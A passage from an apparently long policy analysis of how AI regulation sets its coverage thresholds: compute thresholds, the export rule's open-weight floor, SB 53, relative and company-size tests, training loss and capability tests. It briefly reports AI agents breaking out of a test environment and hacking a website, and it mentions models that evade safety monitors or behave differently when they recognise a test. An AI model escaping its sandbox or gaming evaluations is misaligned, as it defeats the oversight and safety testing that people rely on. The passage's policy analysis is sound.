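The entry is binding, and the arithmetic also supports it, since 2 × 10^25 would be only a fifth of the main threshold. WilmerHale may have used an earlier version. A company that followed its summary would have stayed well below what the law allowed, or applied for a licence it did not need.

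A company that started from Kimi K2.5 could have added sixteen times the model's original training compute before the entry applied, so the allowance was useful only to someone starting from a much larger open model.

In that case it could have covered a considerable gain in capability. DeepSeek made R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further, and the score rose from 133 to 140. Epoch AI's totals for the two models imply that this took about 6% more operations. In its separate estimate for the related R1-Zero, reinforcement learning used a fifth as many operations as pre-training. Both figures are under 25%. A company could have published a large model after pre-training, added the reasoning training in private, and exported the much stronger result without a licence. BIS described the extra training it wanted to permit as "relatively small", but training that uses relatively few operations can still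 add a lot of capability.

### Benchmarks, estimates and missing guidance

Calculating F requires deciding which open model is the most advanced. BIS did not name any benchmarks or explain how to combine them, and the choice of benchmark can change which model comes first. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, compares its largest model with other open ones. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 was far ahead on a test of advanced scientific problems, a model called Inkling was far ahead in factual accuracy, and MiniMax-M3 was best at avoiding made-up answers. The largest K2-Horizon model led on one of the programming tests.

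An index that combines many tests depends less on any single one, but it can hide the abilities that matter most to an export agency. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GLM-5.3 was the best open model for cyber tasks and scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. On Epoch AI's general index, open models had been only about four months behind since January. A closed model could therefore match the best open one in general ability but be better at breaking into computers, and a hostile government would still have good reason to steal it.

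*Sovereign by necessity?* illustrates the difference with an attack scenario in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the scenario once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen the same results, but someone who stole the weights could try to remove the safeguards too.

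Officials would next have had to estimate how many operations it takes to match the chosen model. The only direct way to find out is to train such a model, perhaps several times, so they would have had to extrapolate from other models. The calculation with frozen methods shows how far apart reasonable extrapolations can be. Officials would also have had to decide whether distillation from a closed model counts as a published method, because matching an open model may take very few operations if it does and could take many more if it doesn't.

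BIS gave this work to two government bodies, the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. An exporter could decide for itself that a model was exempt by relying on those bodies' technical opinions or on guidance that BIS would put on its website, or it could send BIS a classification request. The note qualifies its mention of the technical opinions with "should such opinions have been published", so BIS evidently did not assume that they would exist. Without an official number, an exporter had nothing to compare its own training total with. ArentFox Schiff suggested that readers daunted by classifying their own models ask BIS instead.

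It is unclear whether the guidance ever appeared. ArentFox Schiff and WilmerHale described the exemption without giving an official value for the floor or naming the open model that would set it. The guidance was also not urgent, because the floor was so far below 10^26 that a company with a model above the limit could guess that the model was not exempt.

The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025, before exporters had to comply. The clause was therefore never tested.

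## Other ways to keep a threshold current

BIS wanted its threshold to adjust by formula as open-weight models improved. Most AI laws instead set a fixed number that someone can change later. US officials repeatedly changed the limits on fast computers, but the compute thresholds in force for AI models are still the ones lawmakers first set.

### Powers to change the number

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 threshold without a new Act. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the number when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a set period, normally three months. The threshold can move up or down, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes,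 whereas the open-weight floor could only go up. As of 2026, the Commission had not yet changed the threshold.

The Commission may have felt little need to change the threshold because it can already correct mistakes case by case, by exempting models above the threshold or including models below it. But officials can only include a model below the threshold if they know about it, and its developer does not have to notify them.

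An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have given the state's Attorney General a similar power, letting the office adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Legislators removed this power and instead told the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out that the Legislature has to adopt any change itself. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports. The review had therefore changed nothing by early December 2026.

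Even a prompt response by lawmakers would be slow compared with progress in AI. SB 53 passed in 2025 and took effect the following January. If lawmakers acted on the department's first recommendations at the same pace, a new threshold would apply from January 2028, a year after the department proposed it. At the sixfold annual rate of algorithmic progress, developers could by then reach the intended capability with a sixth of the computation, so the new threshold would already be six times too high.

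The California Department of Technology also has to weigh conflicting aims, set out in its document *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Its recommendations should keep the definitions in line with technological developments and the scientific literature, but must also aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a developer can apply before training starts. Those last three aims favour training compute or company size over tests of what a model can do. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

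New York's legislature revised its law in March 2026 but left the threshold at 10^26. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the laws of California, New York and Illinois together as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Similar laws are convenient for developers, but they give each state a reason not to change its threshold alone.

A power to revise a threshold also depends on someone wanting to use it. Computer makers pressed for higher limits because each increase let them sell more machines. Lowering a compute threshold brings more companies under the rules, so few companies other than Anthropic have a commercial reason to ask for it.

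### A line relative to the largest training run

A law could avoid the need for revision by comparing each model with the largest training run so far. It might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, estimates how many models such a line would cover and how many would pass a fixed threshold. The forecast has four steps:

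1. Project the total computation available for AI. One method put its growth at 6.3 times a year and another at 3.4 times. Kumar and Manning gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, which makes about 4.1.
2. Set aside a share of this computation for training models that companies release: 40% in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving customers, experiments and other uses.
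3. Divide the training computation among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run accounted for about 90% of it, and the forecast assumes that this pattern continues.
4. Assume that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training computation, draw models at random until the computation for each size range runs out, and count the models above each line.

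The pattern in step 3 comes from 296 models released between 2017 and 2023. The table gives the results.

| Line | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 in total by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 in total by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | | 14–16 new models a year, 2025–2028 | 6–35 |

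The number of new models above a fixed compute threshold grows every year, while the number trained with close to as much compute as the largest run stays almost constant. A regulator with a fixed staff could plan for fifteen models a year much more easily than for a total that rises fortyfold in under four years.

But the count stays steady largely because of the forecast's own assumptions. Suppose the largest run takes 20% of the year's training computation, and models within a factor of ten of it take 90%, or 4.5 times as much as the largest run. If the average model in that group uses 30% as much computation as the largest, the group contains 15 models, whether total computation has grown fourfold or fortyfold. The count changes only if the industry becomes more or less concentrated.

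Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that, if past trends continue, 11 new models in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the largest run's computation. That number falls to 3 if only one or two companies can afford the largest runs and rises to 56 if investment spreads widely. For a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, the paper projects about 30 models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030 (61 and 528 in the two extreme scenarios). Its middle scenario assumes that the largest runs will keep growing 4.6-fold a year.

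The main drawback of a relative threshold is that it moves with the leading developers even if the risk does not. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold in a year, so does the threshold. If methods also improve sixfold that year, a developer can match a model that was exactly at the old threshold with a sixth as many operations. The new model could then fall below the new threshold by a factor of nearly 28. Measured by capability, a relative threshold goes out of date faster than a fixed one. It would suit a regulator who wants to watch whichever companies are ahead, but not one worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

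A relative line would also have missed a leading model in early 2025. By the end of February, the largest run was GPT-4.5's, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^26 operations, which would have put the line at 3.8 × 10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an estimated 3.3 × 10^25, would have fallen just below it, even though it scored higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's capability index. One company's very large run can therefore exempt its competitors from the rules. The line would also stay high if leading developers moved to smaller runs, because it depends on the largest run to date. Anthropic's disclosure suggests at least one of them has made that move.

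Regulators would also have to know the size of the largest training run. Developers rarely publish such figures, and in late 2026 public statements about the size of leading models differed by more than a factor of ten.

### The dispute over 10^25

That disagreement was over the draft federal bill, with a threshold of 10^25, that David Sacks attributes to Anthropic. In the October post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduces, Sacks said some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

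Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models take around 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so the rule would also cover developers of much less capable systems. Large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, and a safety law might therefore strengthen the leading companies.

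Anthropic's disclosure four days later does not contradict this, since a few models may have taken 10^27 operations to train while others advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26. To decide whether a threshold of 10^26 is too high, a lawmaker needs to know how much compute was used to train the smallest model that deserves attention, but Sacks's figure is for the largest.

Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. At the 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 10^25 cost about $7 million. If the price of computation halves every 18 months, the same run would cost between $2 million and $3 million by late 2026, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest that a threshold of 10^25 would cover about twice as many models by the end of 2028 as one of 10^26. It would probably add fewer companies than models, because one company often releases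 several models.

Adding a company-size test would answer much of this objection. SB 53 already has a $500 million revenue test, though developers below it must still publish a transparency report when they release a model above 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. If a federal law combined that test with a threshold of 10^25, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would only have to publish a report, while Anthropic or OpenAI would also have to meet the law's other requirements. EconoTimes' account of the draft does not mention a size test.

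The combination would still catch some companies that Sacks might want to spare. A retail chain with revenue of $2 billion would meet the size test even if its customer-service model were ordinary. An AI start-up with $60 million in revenue that doubled every year would pass $500 million in just over three years, so "eventually" fairly describes the effect on successful start-ups. By then, though, the company could pay for compliance, so the part of the objection about small firms would no longer apply.

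Lowering the number also helps only for a limited time, since a tenfold cut offsets about one to two years of algorithmic progress. Such a cut would not restore the 2023 standard, because even at the threefold rate, the compute needed to reach that standard has fallen by more than a factor of ten. Lawmakers may no longer want to cover models of that standard, since people have used them for years.

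A lower compute threshold would also not have changed the outcome in every case the law missed. McCandlish blamed the 10^26 threshold for leaving out the incident at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked the site. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state may have meant that the incident was not serious enough, in which case lowering the compute threshold alone would not have helped. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill also used 10^26, so Wiener's complaint is probably about SB 53's other terms.

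### Regulating large developers

Company size could also replace the compute threshold altogether. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying rules to large AI developers instead of to individual models. (Ball, who advised the writers of *Trust but Verify*, has since joined OpenAI.) Such a law would select companies by revenue, research spending or total computing power, and its duties could cover anything they do that creates risk.

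A threshold based on company size avoids most of the difficulties of counting operations. Officials would not have to decide whether synthetic data, reinforcement learning or an abandoned run counts toward a model's total. A company could tell from last year's accounts whether the law applied, before it planned any training. The law could also cover models that a company uses only internally, and the experiments that produce better methods. Algorithmic progress makes a given model cheaper to train without reducing the size of its developer.

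SB 53 counts a company as a large frontier developer only if it has both enough revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the definition still goes out of date as the compute threshold does. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose training runs all stayed below 10^26 would have no duties as a frontier developer. If it had trained a single larger model in the past, it would be a frontier developer, but it would still not have to publish a transparency report for a new model below the threshold. Requiring either condition instead of both would close this gap, but it would also cover every large company that trains models of any size, unless the law specified what sort of AI work counted.

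A test based only on a developer's size also has gaps. A revenue test could miss a new laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing. A research spending test would catch that laboratory but not a small team that starts from a strong open-weight model or discovers a much cheaper method. A spending test that covered only the largest American companies would also leave out developers such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which publish leading open models on much smaller budgets.

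Dollar limits also go out of date, because of inflation and industry growth. They do so more slowly than compute thresholds and in a predictable direction, since a fixed limit covers more companies each year. Lawmakers can index a dollar limit to prices or to the size of the industry, but no comparable index exists for algorithmic progress.

### Training loss as a common limit

Regulators could also measure the model itself. One candidate is training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over n tokens is:

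loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss "and other measurements", and promise not to cross it until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After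 reaching the milestone, developers would set the next limit. This would be an industry agreement, though a law could use the same measure.

Pachocki expects major new abilities to appear when the loss on OpenAI's test, which uses text from the company's own code, reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At that loss, the typical probability given to the right token would be about 50%, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. Cotra and Denain find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI's models eleven months at the earlier rate and would take about seven weeks at the recent rate. Developers who agreed on a limit would have to reach their milestone quickly or stop for some time.

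A limit based on loss accounts for better methods as well as larger training runs. If a new technique reaches the same loss with a tenth of the operations, the limit still applies to the model. For this reason, a METR researcher known as Tenobrus, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), considers loss a much better basis for pacing AI than compute alone. Developers can also estimate loss fairly well in advance, because it falls smoothly as training runs grow.

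Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December. The most important objection is that loss describes a model after pre-training, so it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
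| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

According to Kaplan, loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, "but not an upper bound". For example, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored from 130 to 140.

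Kaplan also objects that a limit on pre-training would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Finally, a developer waiting at the limit could look for better training methods, and progress might then be faster than before when the limit was lifted.

The history of OpenAI's models strongly supports the first objection. Mowshowitz observes that pre-training loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in between came from later training. A regulator tracking only loss would have seen almost no progress. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had similarly criticised compute thresholds for relying on the assumption that larger pre-training runs were the way to make models more capable. Loss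 has fallen recently, which makes it more informative than it was in 2025, but it still measures only pre-training.

A limit on loss per token is also hard to apply across companies, because they split text into tokens, the units a model reads, in different ways. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies test their models on the same thousand words. The first company's model splits them into 1,300 tokens with a loss of 0.80 per token, and the second company's into 1,600 tokens with a loss of 0.65 per token. Both total losses are 1,040, so the models predict the text equally well, but only the second has fallen below a limit of 0.70 per token.

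Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but each company would still be measuring loss on its own text. A common test would need text that every company had kept out of its training data. OpenAI's test set is small, and Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden change in the company's curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

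Even if losses were perfectly comparable, regulators would still not know where to set the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz also quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The window of 0.68 to 0.70 is extrapolated from recent progress, and Pachocki does not claim to know which abilities will appear there.

### Tests of capability

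Kaplan would rather measure finished models. According to Faisal, the proposal combines a general capability score, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working at the companies would check the results, including those for models the public cannot use.

A score for the finished model reflects every source of ability, including reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data. It also reflects gains from inference if testers let the model think for as long as a determined user would. A limit of 145 on Anthropic's version of the index would have separated o3 from GPT-4o and o1, which neither loss nor pre-training compute could do. Better training methods do not make such a limit obsolete, because it still applies to a model that reaches 145 with fewer operations.

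The tests themselves go out of date within a year or two, so someone has to keep writing harder ones and linking the new scores to the old. A regulator who cares about one ability can use hazard tests, which check whether a model can do something specific and dangerous, such as complete an attack on a computer network. Hazard tests need expert testers and often secrecy, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, and Pachocki expects this to continue. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can pass when it should fail.

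Timing is a harder problem, because test results come too late to guide how a company secures the training run. The company can test unfinished versions, and forecasts from earlier models help, but a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o1 would have been difficult to predict from pre-training. Someone also has to decide which models to test. Unlike a compute filter, a filter based on developer size would require large developers to test all their leading models, and would miss only small developers.

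The table compares the options. The first and last columns come from considerations that California gave its Department of Technology. The ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Option | Predictable before training? | Resistance to ageing | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold with a power to revise it | Yes, unless the number changes during the project | Depends on how quickly someone uses the power | Low, but outsiders cannot easily confirm the count |
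| Lower fixed threshold of 10^25 | Yes | Poor: slips tenfold in about one to two years | Low per model, for roughly twice as many models |
| Fraction of the largest training run | Partly: a competitor's run can move the line | Good for the number of models, very poor for capability | Moderate: requires totals from every leading developer |
| Size of the developer | Yes, from the previous year's accounts | Fairly good, if lawmakers index the sum | Low |
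| Training loss | Roughly | Good for pre-training, poor for reinforcement learning | Moderate: requires a common unit and unseen test text |
| Capability and hazard tests | No | Good, if testers keep replacing the tests | High: requires experts and access to each model |
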